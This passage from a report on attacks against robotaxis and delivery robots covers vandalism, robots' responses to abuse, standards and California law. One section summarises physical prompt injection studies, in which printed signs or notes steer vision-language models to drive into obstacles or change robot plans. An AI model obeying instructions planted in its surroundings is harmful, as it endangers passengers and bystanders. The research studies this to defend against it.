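*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied the 2018 method to a real 35 mph sign, with paper strips covering about a fifth of it. Four standard recognition programs each classified photographs taken from four distances, and together they got 6 of the 16 answers right. Versions trained to resist such attacks got 12 right. The test did not involve a vehicle, and the farthest photograph was taken from less than five metres away, which a car travelling at 30 mph covers in about a third of a second.

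### Written words that a robot may obey

Prompt injection means putting an instruction into material that a language model was only supposed to read. If a robot reads its surroundings, anyone who can put up a notice can try to instruct it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes this with the phrase "the physical world becomes a prompt channel". Customers who talk a shop's software agent into a bad deal, by contrast, use a channel meant for them.

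*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test on a real machine. The researchers put a small robotic vehicle behind another one, so the right decision was to stop, and placed a printed sign with an instruction to go in view of its camera. The camera took photographs from different positions and in different light, and a vision-language model chose a driving command for each.

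| Model | Chose to go with no sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These percentages count wrong commands, not collisions. GPT-4o sometimes identified a collision risk but still treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. In a separate simulation, a drone always landed on a clear roof rather than one covered in debris. After the researchers added a sign to the debris-covered roof, the drone chose that roof in 92 per cent of flights.

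Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. Their software searched for effective wording and then adjusted the sign's appearance. Some plain signs failed, and in one case a word had no effect on the model until the researchers changed the sign's colours.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested ordinary printed notes without this kind of search. They gave three models photographs of a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and baskets, and asked each to plan how a robot arm should sort the items, though no robot carried out the plans. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that claimed some official authority worked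 more than half the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked.

In 99.9 per cent of the successful trials, the model mentioned the note when explaining its plan. It had read the words accurately but followed instructions from the wrong source, so a sharper camera wouldn't help. Misleading labels can instead make a model misidentify what it sees. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

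Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* attack success rates above 80 per cent using a camera on a real ground vehicle. They note that vision–language models are still mostly too slow for safety-critical driving decisions, and that in cars they mainly describe or interpret the scene. The results are therefore a warning about robots that let these models choose their actions, but they don't show that a poster could steer today's robotaxis. The tested models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and newer ones may be better or worse at resisting such signs.

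Covering all the text in the image kept every one of Samarakoon's notes from working. But a robot that can't read is of little use in a pharmacy or a warehouse, and on a road it could be dangerous. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes the difficulty as telling helpful signs from misleading ones in places full of both. Missing a genuine warning is also a problem, even when nobody has tampered with anything. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had, without any tampering, driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026: *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

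### How often the public does this

No operator or researcher appears to have published a count of deliberately blocked cameras. The clearest case so far happened in San Francisco in 2024, when someone tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo carrying Robert Moreno. Choudhry and Das cite other attacks in the city, including one in which a group sprayed graffiti on Waymos with passengers inside. These attacks show that vandals can reach the cameras, but it is unclear whether they were aiming for them.

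The Denver eggings are similarly ambiguous, because egg on a lens would block it, but Stumpf doesn't mention any blocked cameras. Tangermann writes that protesters, including the Denver man, stop Waymos by blocking their cameras with traffic cones, but the man's cones worked as obstacles, so the cars must have detected them.

There seems to be no documented case of a member of the public using a deceptive sign or a written command against a working robotaxi or delivery robot. The person who wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on a robot in Philadelphia was presumably addressing other pedestrians. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since successful tricks are hard to notice. Even so, paint is probably far more common than trick signs because it is easier to use.

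### What paint and signs require, and what other sensors change

Anyone who can reach a lens can cover it, and this works whatever software the car runs. Hiding a road sign from a car with stickers takes a computer, a recognition program to test them on and some luck, since the car's own software may react differently. Even the specialists on Wang's team failed with 28 of their 30 combinations. Written notes take much less skill. Samarakoon's notes needed only a printer and worked more than a quarter of the time on two models. If robots controlled by such models become common on the street, misleading them could take very little skill.

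The attacks also suit different aims. Paint mostly makes a car stop, which is enough for someone who is angry or bored. A sign designed to fool a car could make it do something specific and dangerous, but someone who only wants to delay a robotaxi can just stand in front of it.

Additional sensors help most with detecting whether an object is present. A car with lidar or radar can still detect the van ahead when its camera lens is painted over. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, reports that printed patterns that hide an object or create a false one can lead to driving errors, mainly in cars that rely on cameras alone. The review does not state this limit for patterns that make the camera mistake one kind of object for another.

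Lidar can confirm that a stop sign exists but can't correct a misreading, because the sign reflects a laser pulse in much the same way whatever is printed on it. A stored map might correct the misreading if it records what the sign should say, but it wouldn't help with temporary roadworks. In Burbano's experiment the obstacle was real, so a separate sensor that stopped the vehicle whenever something was close ahead could have overridden the model.

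When paint blocks a camera, lidar and radar can't show the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. The car's safest response may be to stop, but that is probably what the vandal wanted. Overlapping cameras could fill in some of the missing view. REVIVE assumes that the attacker covers one lens and leaves the other sensors alone, but someone with spray paint could cover several sensors on a stationary car in under a minute.

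## What a machine can do when it is attacked

Most delivery robots and robotaxis stop and wait when attacked, much as they would for any other obstacle. Robots that can talk or gesture have more options. *Reaction to physical assault*, a design guide by Layer and Pollmann of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, says a robot should try to stop both the current assault and future ones. Hitting back could injure someone, so researchers have instead programmed robots to leave, speak, show emotion or win over bystanders. They have mostly tested small or humanoid robots indoors. The results are least useful for cars, which could run someone over while trying to get away.

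### Escaping towards adults

Dražen Brščić and colleagues worked with Robovie 2 in the Osaka shopping complex where children hit and kicked it. The robot had little success talking children out of this, so the team looked for a way to move it out of reach, according to Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*.

According to IEEE Spectrum, Brščić's team presented a system in 2015 that used their observations of the children to estimate the probability of abuse. The estimate depends on how long someone has been interacting with the robot, how crowded the area is, and whether people taller or shorter than 1.4 metres are nearby. Height is a rough way of telling adults from children. The team combined this statistical model with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before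 it began. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a more crowded area or a taller person, so that an adult could step in.

The robot suffered less abuse in the real mall when it used this program, so escape is one of the few responses that researchers have shown to work in public. But a robot that keeps away from children will suffer less abuse by them even if no adult ever protects it. Nishiwaki and colleagues, whose team includes Brščić, acknowledge that the robot has to interrupt its work to escape, and they note that hiding also tends to reduce abuse but has the same drawback. The number of abusive acts per completed task would therefore be a better measure than the number of acts alone.

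A simple calculation shows when leaving is worthwhile. Suppose that a detour takes c minutes, that abuse would cost the robot L minutes, and that the detour always prevents the abuse. If p is the probability of abuse, leaving saves time on average only when

pL > c

If a detour takes 2 minutes and abuse would delay the robot by 30, the detour saves time on average only when the chance of abuse exceeds 1 in 15. A group of unsupervised children in a mall might sometimes pose that much risk. A delivery robot would seldom face it, since only 11 of 10,000 Serve deliveries failed for any reason. If it fled from every group of teenagers, it would probably waste far more time than it saved.

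The height rule also relies on adults to protect the robot. When someone kicked over a delivery robot in Philadelphia at midnight, the tallest people nearby may well have been the attackers, and the rule could have sent the robot towards them.

### Talking to the attacker

In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, Briggs and Scheutz reported some of the first experimental evidence that a robot's spoken protests and shows of emotion can promote ethical behaviour in people. They were interested in conflicts between robots and their operators. Unlike an operator, a stranger on the street may have no reason to listen to a robot's objection.

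Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Please Be Nice*, simulated encounters with increasingly severe bullying of a robot and varied what the robot did and how it spoke. Empathetic replies quickly reduced people's tendency to bully, which the researchers attribute to remorse and a greater awareness of the social situation. They warn that a person's underlying disposition may override this effect.

The result is plausible, since *Mindless Robots get Bullied* linked verbal aggression to attributing less mind to a robot, and an empathetic reply may make a robot seem to have more of a mind. But a simulated encounter leaves out the watching friends who drive much of the escalation among children. Robovie failed to persuade children in a real mall, which is a reason not to expect too much from speech.

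A field report from a New Zealand university is more discouraging. A researcher secretly controlled Nao, the gift-giving robot in *Too good to be true*, from a few metres away while it offered passers-by cookies. Twenty-one people took cookies without waiting for an offer, and nine touched the robot uninvited, eight of whom repeatedly pressed its power button. Nao responded with "Do not touch me" or "Do not take a cookie without my permission". Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters had to go over and tell them to stop.

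Nao gave blunt orders rather than empathetic replies, so this doesn't contradict the findings of Luo and colleagues. It also doesn't show that the orders made matters worse, since there was no silent Nao for comparison. Someone who has already pressed a robot's power button several times might well press it again even if the robot says nothing. Still, these people didn't know they were in a study, so their laughter is probably better evidence of how people react in the street than remorse in a simulation.

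A talking robot can also refuse to continue the conversation. Nishiwaki and colleagues mention research suggesting that "love withdrawal", in which a parent responds to misbehaviour by withholding affection, could help against robot abuse by children. The cathedral robot in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* did something similar when it ended its conversation with a group, and a visitor responded with an insult. The robot had no other sanction to use and, as a table-top head, couldn't leave, so the visitor could keep insulting it.

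A robot's reply to an attacker also affects bystanders. *Can you let me go?* (2024) is about whether people nearby feel safe and comfortable around delivery robots that respond aloud to physical bullying, and whether they accept the robots' presence. A shout loud enough to drive off an attacker might also frighten passers-by and convince them that the robot shouldn't be on the pavement.

### Getting angry

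Nishiwaki and colleagues tried anger because people commonly use it to stop others from mistreating them. They asked ten members of their laboratory how they would react if they were an abused robot, then had colleagues act out the reactions. From this they designed three kinds of anger for a Robovie robot. In "furious" anger, the robot spoke loudly and fast and swung its arm. In "quiet" anger, it looked down and spoke in a lower voice. In "scolding" anger, it pointed and lectured.

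The robot had an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by 2 points a second while someone blocked it and fell by half a point a second once the way was clear. The robot was polite below 65, showed mild anger from 65 and showed strong anger from 95. If the score started at 0, a child who blocked the robot would see mild anger after 32.5 seconds and strong anger after 47.5. The robot took 70 seconds to become polite again after reaching the maximum, so a child who stepped aside at that point and came back half a minute later would find it still angry.

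Twenty-three Japanese children aged 7 to 9 each spent six minutes with each version of the robot, including one that only asked them politely to move. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a new robot. A student first showed the child how to block it and invited the child to try, then sat in a corner. The researchers then counted how often the child blocked the robot.

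On average, children blocked the polite robot 4.65 times and the furious one 2.91 times, a fall of 37 per cent. Quiet and scolding anger had no clear effect, and none of the three kinds of anger significantly reduced the total time children spent blocking the robot. Some children blocked it for long periods no matter how it behaved.

The children understood that the robot was angry, but 13 of the 23 expressed curiosity or amusement about its behaviour. One said, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity." The researchers suspect that furious anger worked because it was scary, though they didn't measure fear. Nine children described the furious robot as scary, but seven said the same of the scolding one, which didn't clearly deter them.

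Nishiwaki and colleagues tested anger only against obstruction by one child at a time, after an adult had given permission. They didn't test whether it prevents kicking, or whether it works when a child is trying to impress friends, so their result is narrower than their claim that anger is an effective deterrent from further escalation.

They also recommend that a robot in real use should be slower to show anger, and show it only to children who keep ignoring polite requests. That would frighten fewer children, but it conflicts with the advice of Yamada's team to intervene early, since a robot that waits may still be making polite requests when a second child joins in.

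### Winning over bystanders

A robot that can't stop an attacker might get someone else to do it. Tan and colleagues took this idea from research on school bullying, which found that other children step in unprompted in 20 to 25 per cent of episodes. Among primary school pupils, this stops the bullying more than half the time. If both figures applied to the same children, their peers would end at least a tenth of episodes.

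In the experiment, 48 adults, one at a time, learned Braille symbols on a tablet alongside an actor posing as another participant. The toy robot Cozmo was on the table. The experimenter left the room so that her authority wouldn't influence the participants. Whenever the actor made one of his scripted mistakes, he vented his frustration on Cozmo, at first with insults such as "stupid toy" and later by lifting the robot up, shaking it and knocking it over.

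Cozmo either ignored the abuse, acted sad and then angry, or shut down by looking sad, lowering its head and going blank for 15 seconds. In half the sessions it was also "empathetic", reacting happily to correct answers and sadly to wrong ones.

Forty-five of the 48 participants set Cozmo upright again. Thirty-eight did so in front of the actor, after about seven seconds on average, and the other seven waited until he had left the room. Twenty-seven made comments that discouraged the abuse, but nobody told the actor outright to stop. One of the most direct remarks was "You probably shouldn't do that".

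Participants rated the verbal mistreatment as worse when Cozmo shut down (6.63 out of 7) than when it acted sad and angry (5.13) or ignored the abuse (5.06). They also felt more distress when it shut down than when it displayed emotion. Cozmo's response had no significant effect on how many people helped, but 94 per cent of participants righted the robot, which left little room for a better response to increase that number.

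Tan and colleagues conclude that shutting down seemed the most effective way for the robot to motivate people to help, but this goes beyond their results. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that a robot's emotional reactions can induce bystanders to intervene. Bystanders did intervene, but about as readily when the robot didn't react at all. The robot's angry noises annoyed some people, and five gave this as a reason for intervening.

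Nishiwaki and colleagues also describe an experiment by Connolly and others (2020), in which other robots reacted when someone mistreated a robot in their group, and their reactions prompted people to help. The method would be hard to use on a pavement, where a delivery robot usually travels alone. Like Tan's experiment, the experiment by Connolly and others took place in a laboratory with small robots and only two people present.

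### What bystanders say and what they do

Tan and colleagues filmed the participants and asked them whether they had intervened. The participants' answers often disagreed with the video, and Cozmo's empathetic behaviour had opposite effects on filmed and self-reported intervention.

| Measure | Indifferent Cozmo | Empathetic Cozmo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who moved it during the task | 12 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
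| Average number of comments about the abuse | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| Participants who said they had intervened | 10 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

People with the empathetic robot were more likely to believe they had defended it and less likely to move it. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in comments could be due to chance. Tan and colleagues suggest that participants felt freer to move the indifferent robot because it had no obvious part in the task.

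Across both versions, 27 people said they had intervened, but on video 10 of them neither discouraged the actor nor moved or touched the robot during the task. The other 21 said they hadn't intervened, but nine of them had made discouraging comments and 19 had set the robot upright. If setting Cozmo upright doesn't count as intervening, people's answers matched the video in at most 29 of 48 cases. Much of the mismatch probably comes from different understandings of "intervene", which is a problem for any survey that asks people whether they would intervene.

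Research based on videos has a further weakness, because viewers have nobody to confront. Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), a sponsored article, summarises experiments in which Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University in South Korea showed people videos of customers mistreating service robots. Some viewers came to see the rudeness as normal, which could lead them to copy it, while others felt empathy and concern. The reaction depended partly on how humanlike the robot was and on the viewer's moral identity, meaning how important being moral is to their self-image.

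Gong recommends expressive eyes and emotive voices to encourage empathy, and signs and recorded reminders to discourage mistreatment. But the empathy people feel while watching a screen, like the anger viewers reported in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, doesn't show that anyone would approach an attacker. Gong's finding about copying is easier to connect with public behaviour because it fits the escalation among children in Japanese malls. A robot that draws a crowd may therefore gain defenders or give its attacker an audience, as happened during the attack on Doug Fulop's Waymo.

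Helping is also less common outside the laboratory, even when there is no attacker to face. Passers-by helped the leaflet robot in Japan less than half the time. The people who defended Cozmo, a toy robot, were sitting within reach of it, and the actor never threatened them. Jag Gonzalez confronted a real attacker in Los Angeles, but that didn't stop the kicking.

### What the responses cost

Programming a robot to escape from attackers can delay its deliveries, and it can cause worse problems if people learn how the program works. A group could then drive the robot off its route by walking towards it, perhaps into a road or away from its customer. This would give people who enjoy controlling a robot a new way to do it, much as a car's automatic stop lets a pedestrian hold the car in place.

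Pleading can also reward the attacker, because it is more entertaining than silence. In Tan's experiment, ignoring the abuse didn't noticeably reduce the help Cozmo received, so designers might lose little by keeping a robot quiet while someone is teasing it. But the adults in that experiment were mostly willing to help anyway, and a silent robot on a busy street might go unnoticed.

Displays of feeling may also deceive people. Cozmo's sadness was an animation that the researchers chose from a software library, and Robovie's anger was a number that rose while someone stood in front of the robot. Yet 15 of the 23 children in the anger experiment said that at least some of the robots looked troubled. Others weren't convinced, including one who said that robots "don't have a heart". Tan and colleagues explained the purpose of their experiment to participants afterwards, but nobody does this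 for a child who has just made a delivery robot act upset.

Nishiwaki and colleagues give arguments for and against robots showing anger, but don't settle the question. If children see others abuse a robot without consequences, they may learn to bully people, so letting a school's robot show limited anger might be justified if parents and teachers agree. People also accept anger from a dog that someone keeps poking. But a dog's anger evolved to protect the dog, whereas a company decides when its robot should frighten someone. The researchers also ask who would be responsible if the robot frightened a child too much.

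A robot can also ask for help without pretending to suffer. When Tan's participants explained why they had righted Cozmo or intervened, 18 answers mentioned feeling bad for it, but 14 mentioned wanting it to work and nine mentioned wanting to avoid damage. Tan and colleagues suggest that robots without social features could appeal to these practical concerns. A fallen delivery robot could truthfully say that it can't get up and that a customer is waiting for the meal inside. This might persuade a passer-by to stand it up, though it probably wouldn't stop someone who is still kicking it.

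## What operators, standards and the law can do

A robot can flee, protest or call for help only if its makers expected someone to attack it. Engineers write down these expectations in a threat model, a statement of who may attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Published standards for cars each cover different causes of harm, and an ordinary hostile passer-by does not fit neatly under any of them.

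### Where the standards put a hostile passer-by

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers faults in cars, such as a brake controller that fails, in ISO 26262. Its *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers cars that behave dangerously without any fault, for instance by mistaking a road sign for a vehicle and braking hard. ISO 21448 includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and remote assistance, but excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use".

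ISO (2022) may or may not cover someone who deliberately blocks a robotaxi, depending on their intent. The standard includes misuse by "other road participants" and the effects of a car's surroundings, but its definition of misuse excludes using the system "with the intention to cause harm". It therefore probably covers a teenager who steps out to see whether the car brakes, but probably not a man who holds the bumper while his friend smashes the windows, though the car may have to respond to both in the same way.

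ISO defines a hazard as something caused by the vehicle's own hazardous behaviour, and the minimal risk condition as a state that reduces risk. A robotaxi that stops for an attacker is behaving as intended, so an engineer who follows these definitions might never list an attacker keeping it stopped as a hazard.

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) doesn't clearly cover physical attacks on vehicles. It defines an attacker broadly enough to include anyone, and it counts a system's availability among the things worth protecting, so it arguably covers paint on a lens that makes a camera unavailable. But the standard is about the security of electrical and electronic systems, so it doesn't cover a brick thrown through a side window.

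UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers foreseeable misuse and abuse as well as physical attacks, such as damage to sensors, according to the scope published by the American National Standards Institute. It does not cover most of information security.

| What someone does | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out to test the car | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered |
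| Holds the car still to frighten a passenger | Probably excluded, because of the intent | Doubtful | Covered as abuse |
| Paints over a camera | Covers blocked sensors, but probably not the deliberate act | Arguable | Covered |
| Smashes a window | Not covered | Not covered | Covered as a physical attack |
| Breaks into the software over a network | Excluded | Covered | Requires a security plan |

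The two ISO standards may therefore both leave out hostile passers-by, but a developer who also follows UL 4600 has to consider them. That developer must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Following UL 4600 doesn't guarantee that the developer will deal with hostile passers-by well, and ANSI's scope describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Such standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Both ISO standards cover only road vehicles, so they may not apply to a delivery robot on a pavement.

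### A threat model for a robotaxi with passengers

A robotaxi is easy to attack because anyone can see that nobody is driving, find out that the car stops for people, and reach its windows and most of its sensors. A few attackers bring tools. Fortune (2025) mentions a man with a hatchet who chased several Cruise robotaxis around San Francisco.

Attackers differ more in their aims, and a sensible response depends on those aims and on who could get hurt.

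| Attacker | Ability | Aim | Who suffers | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful pedestrian | Stands in the way briefly | A reaction | Passengers and traffic, through delay | Wait and tell the passengers why |
| Protester with a cone | Disables the car and leaves | Publicity or fewer robotaxis | People stuck behind, including ambulance crews | Send someone to remove the cone |
| Repeat vandal | Slashes tyres, breaks sensors | Damage or revenge | Mostly the company | Keep the evidence and repair the car |
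| Enraged stranger | Punches, kicks, climbs on the car | Damage or fear | Passengers | Sound an alarm, call the police, leave if the way is clear |
| Robber or harasser | Traps the car and tries the doors | Access to a passenger | Passengers | Keep the doors locked, call the police, leave if the way is clear |
| Crowd during unrest | Surrounds and burns the car | A barricade, a symbol or fun | Passengers, neighbours, firefighters | Avoid the area, let passengers out early, abandon the car |

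A playful pedestrian and an enraged one may look the same for the first few seconds. A self-driving car should therefore respond to what people do, such as breaking glass, and to what its passengers report, rather than guess motives from how someone approaches. A call from a frightened passenger is much better evidence of an attack than software flagging a person in the road as a threat.

A company should be prepared to lose an empty robotaxi rather than risk injuring someone to protect it, for example by driving at a vandal to save the windscreen. If passengers are inside, protecting them may justify some risk to the attacker, but not to bystanders, who took no part in the attack.

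### Ten minutes on Lombard Street

The May 2026 attack on a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson on Lombard Street is a hard test of these responses. Watson told the San Francisco Chronicle that for about ten minutes he couldn't sound a horn or get customer service to move the car, while two men shattered the windscreen in front of his seat (summarised in Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

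Waymo could let passengers sound the horn, but only after contacting support, which would limit pranks. The horn might not stop an attacker, but it might wake someone who could call the police.

Moving the car is harder, though California law gives the authorities more say over it than a passenger has. *SB 1246* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a company running driverless vehicles to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Its remote operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as an official directs. The law's definition of "emergency response official" includes dispatchers, so a trapped passenger who calls 911 may reach someone whose directions carry more weight with the company than the passenger's requests.

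No dispatcher appears to have used this power to free a passenger from an attack. The list of abilities is joined by "or", so a company might argue that being able to immobilise the car is enough. A dispatcher also can't see whether somebody's foot is beside a wheel, while the company's remote staff can at least look through the car's cameras. A three-way call between the passenger, the dispatcher and a remote worker would combine the dispatcher's authority with the remote worker's view of the street. Moving the car would still depend on a good connection and a clear path, and neither is certain during an attack.

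SB 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026, adds to these duties from July 2028. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once, and they must send local technicians immediately after learning of a crash or other incident. The capacity rule could matter most during unrest or a holiday. Barmann reports that Waymos became stuck in traffic lanes across parts of San Francisco on 4 July 2026. A passenger attacked on such a night might have to wait for help while remote workers deal with many stalled cars.

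The law mainly addresses disruption caused by autonomous vehicles rather than attacks on them. Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* describes the bill's purpose as helping emergency workers deal with cars that break down, block traffic or get in their way. A technician can take a cone off a bonnet, but would need to be very close by to help someone in Watson's position.

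### Staying away, locking up and making repairs cheap

The best way for an operator to protect passengers from a crowd is to keep its cars away. Waymo suspended service in parts of Los Angeles during the protests of June 2025. It also appears to have withdrawn from parts of San Francisco for a weekend, judging by a San Francisco Standard headline repeated in UCLA IoES's *Rajit Gadh for the The San Francisco Standard*. California officials can now order a withdrawal. Within two minutes of receiving an emergency message, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

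That deadline applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure, so it won't help a car that people have already surrounded. Withdrawing cars also deprives residents of rides, including those who had nothing to do with the trouble. Withdrawing them for an afternoon because of a march seems reasonable, but dropping a neighbourhood because someone keeps slashing tyres there would punish the neighbours and show the vandal that slashing tyres gets the cars removed.

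Locked doors protect a passenger only while the inside of the car is safer than the street. Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the second edition of UL 4600, added a requirement that an occupant can get out safely, on demand and without conditions. Getting out may be unsafe when an attacker is at the door, as Doug Fulop judged in January, but staying is worse if the car is on fire. Rajit Gadh, a UCLA professor, thinks companies may add temperature and odour sensors, which could warn a passenger early to leave. The passenger still needs to be able to get out without waiting for a support worker's approval.

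Operators of delivery robots can rely more on noise and sturdy construction because the robots carry no passengers. Jonathan Boeri, Coco's operations manager, told Semafor that the alarm on its robots "tends to deter tampering", but he gave no figures. An alarm could also entertain the kind of person who enjoyed Nao's protests. Serve's robots are sturdy, so a kick costs the company less and may be less satisfying for the kicker.

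Cars are harder to build this way because their most useful sensors need a clear view of the surroundings. The man who attacked a Waymo in East Hollywood in July pulled devices off its roof, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*. Sensors that a mechanic can swap quickly would return the car to service sooner, but they would not protect a passenger during an attack.

### What the law protects

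Attacking a machine can be a crime even if the machine has no rights, because it is somebody's property. Section 594 of California's Penal Code forbids maliciously defacing, damaging or destroying another person's property, and prosecutors can charge damage of $400 or more as a felony. A broken robotaxi windscreen will probably reach that amount, but a scuffed delivery robot may not.

Obstruction that leaves no damage is harder to prosecute. Another section of the code, 647c, makes it an offence to wilfully and maliciously obstruct "the free movement of any person" in a public place. Someone who puts a cone on the bonnet of an empty robotaxi obstructs no passenger. They might still be liable for obstructing the people stuck behind it, or for tampering with a vehicle, but neither charge is as clear a fit as vandalism is for slashing a tyre. In Denver, where a different state's law applies,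 prosecutors have called the eggings a civil matter.

Trapping an occupied robotaxi can be a much more serious offence than trapping an empty one, provided the police and prosecutors treat the passenger as a victim. Confining the passenger unlawfully can be false imprisonment, and threatening to kill them can be a crime if it puts them in sustained fear.

Criminal charges don't always seem to reflect the danger to passengers. In August 2025, the San Francisco District Attorney charged Walker Reed Quinn with three counts of vandalism above $400 and one count of vandalism below $400 with prior vandalism convictions. According to the charges, he dived onto a Waymo's bonnet on 4 July and put a cone on its sensors. He allegedly damaged two more cars within half an hour on 29 July, and caved in the windscreen of a fourth on 11 August with a passenger inside. Only the last alleged attack put a passenger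 in danger, but all four counts announced are for vandalism. Prosecutors may have had good reasons for this, since damage is easier to prove than a passenger's fear.

Something similar happened to Watson when the police classified the attack as "malicious mischief". Barmann asks why it was "not even" felony vandalism, but the Penal Code's vandalism law comes under the heading "Malicious Mischief", so the label is less dismissive than it sounds. The more serious problem is that the label describes an offence against Waymo's property. Barmann reports that the police could not seek a warrant for the car's footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

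Watson had also asked Waymo for the footage himself, but the company refused, saying he had no proper legal justification. If the police had investigated the attack as a crime against him, they would presumably have had their own reason to seek the video, whatever Waymo wanted.

SB 1246 places duties on companies and lets cities sue for civil penalties when a company breaks certain rules, but it doesn't create an offence of attacking a driverless vehicle. Such an offence would add little in cases of smashed windows, which vandalism law already covers. It could be more useful against people who knowingly trap an occupied car. Legislators would have to word it narrowly, or it could also apply to a teenager who stepped in front of a car for ten seconds to see what would happen.

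### Waymo sues and Serve shrugs

Waymo and Serve respond to attacks on their machines in nearly opposite ways. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company works with the police to "pursue the people who are committing these crimes against our fleet" (O'Kane 2025, *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*). Serve usually doesn't call the police or try to identify the attackers.

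Waymo's two lawsuits in 2024 were its first against alleged vandals, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. The Independent reports that one suit accused Ronaile Burton of damaging the tyres of 19 robotaxis in three days. Waymo sought about $22,000 in compensation, or roughly $1,160 a car, and about $66,000 in punitive damages. The other suit accused Konstantine Nikka-Sher Piterman of deliberately ramming a Waymo with a Tesla, and sought about $46,000 in compensation and $137,000 in punitive damages.

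A civil suit has a lower standard of proof than a prosecution, and a company can bring one when prosecutors won't act. The threat of a suit is weak if the defendant has no money, however large the punitive damages. Courts may also refuse other remedies. Waymo asked for a restraining order against Burton and didn't get one, for reasons that Futurism calls unclear.

Suing can also make a company look petty. Waymo also wanted Piterman to delete a post saying "this Waymo just rekt me", which it considered defamatory. Piterman blamed the robotaxi for the collision, so it was disputed whether the collision was an attack.

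It is mostly reasonable for Waymo and Serve to respond differently to attacks. A Waymo is expensive and may have someone inside, whereas a delivery robot is far cheaper and carries food. Serve also needs pedestrians to like its robots, and calling the police on every student who kicks one would make that harder. But if Serve doesn't identify attackers, it can't easily tell whether repeated attacks are the work of many people or one.

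Waymo's policy also looks less firm in Watson's case than in Mawakana's statement. If the police needed Waymo to press charges before they could seek the footage, and still couldn't seek it in July, Waymo apparently hadn't pressed charges two months after the attack. It may have had reasons it hasn't made public. From Watson's side, though, Waymo had declined to drive him away and then had the decision about whether to pursue the men who attacked him.

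### Whether cameras and charges deter anyone

Robotaxi cameras can provide strong evidence of vandalism. Prosecutors charged Burton with 17 counts of vandalism, and the cars' cameras had recorded every alleged incident, according to NBC Bay Area's *Alleged San Francisco driverless car tire slasher charged with vandalism*. Burton pleaded not guilty. KQED reports that police arrested Burton over three Waymo attacks and another incident, released Burton two days later, and arrested Burton again on 3 July after finding a connection to 17 more slashings.

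If the allegations are true, the cameras helped the police after the attacks but didn't deter Burton, who kept slashing the tires of cars visibly covered in them. All the alleged attacks on Waymos took place by the date of the first arrest, so that arrest may have stopped them, but Burton was free for only five days before the second arrest, which is too short a time to tell.

The District Attorney alleges that Quinn committed the 2025 offences while on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. If this is correct, an earlier charge evidently didn't deter him.

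Neither case can show whether deterrence works in general, because court files leave out people who were deterred. The companies could test this by checking whether attacks per mile fall after a well-publicised arrest, or by comparing robots with and without alarms on the same streets. Waymo, Serve and Coco do not appear to have published any such analysis, so the claim that cameras, alarms or prosecutions reduce attacks rests on little more than its plausibility and Boeri's remark.

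Deterrence through camera footage is more plausible for some attackers than others. In the crossing game, a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of receiving it, and footage raises that chance only if someone identifies the attacker and then acts. This might deter a sober adult with a job to lose, but it seems less likely to deter a man in a rage or someone who expects to go unnoticed in a crowd. After a crowd burned a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, investigators identified a 14-year-old suspect, and prosecutors filed charges, according to KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming*. The investigation produced a result, but a child in a cheering crowd had probably not considered the chance of being caught.

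### Recording everyone to catch a few

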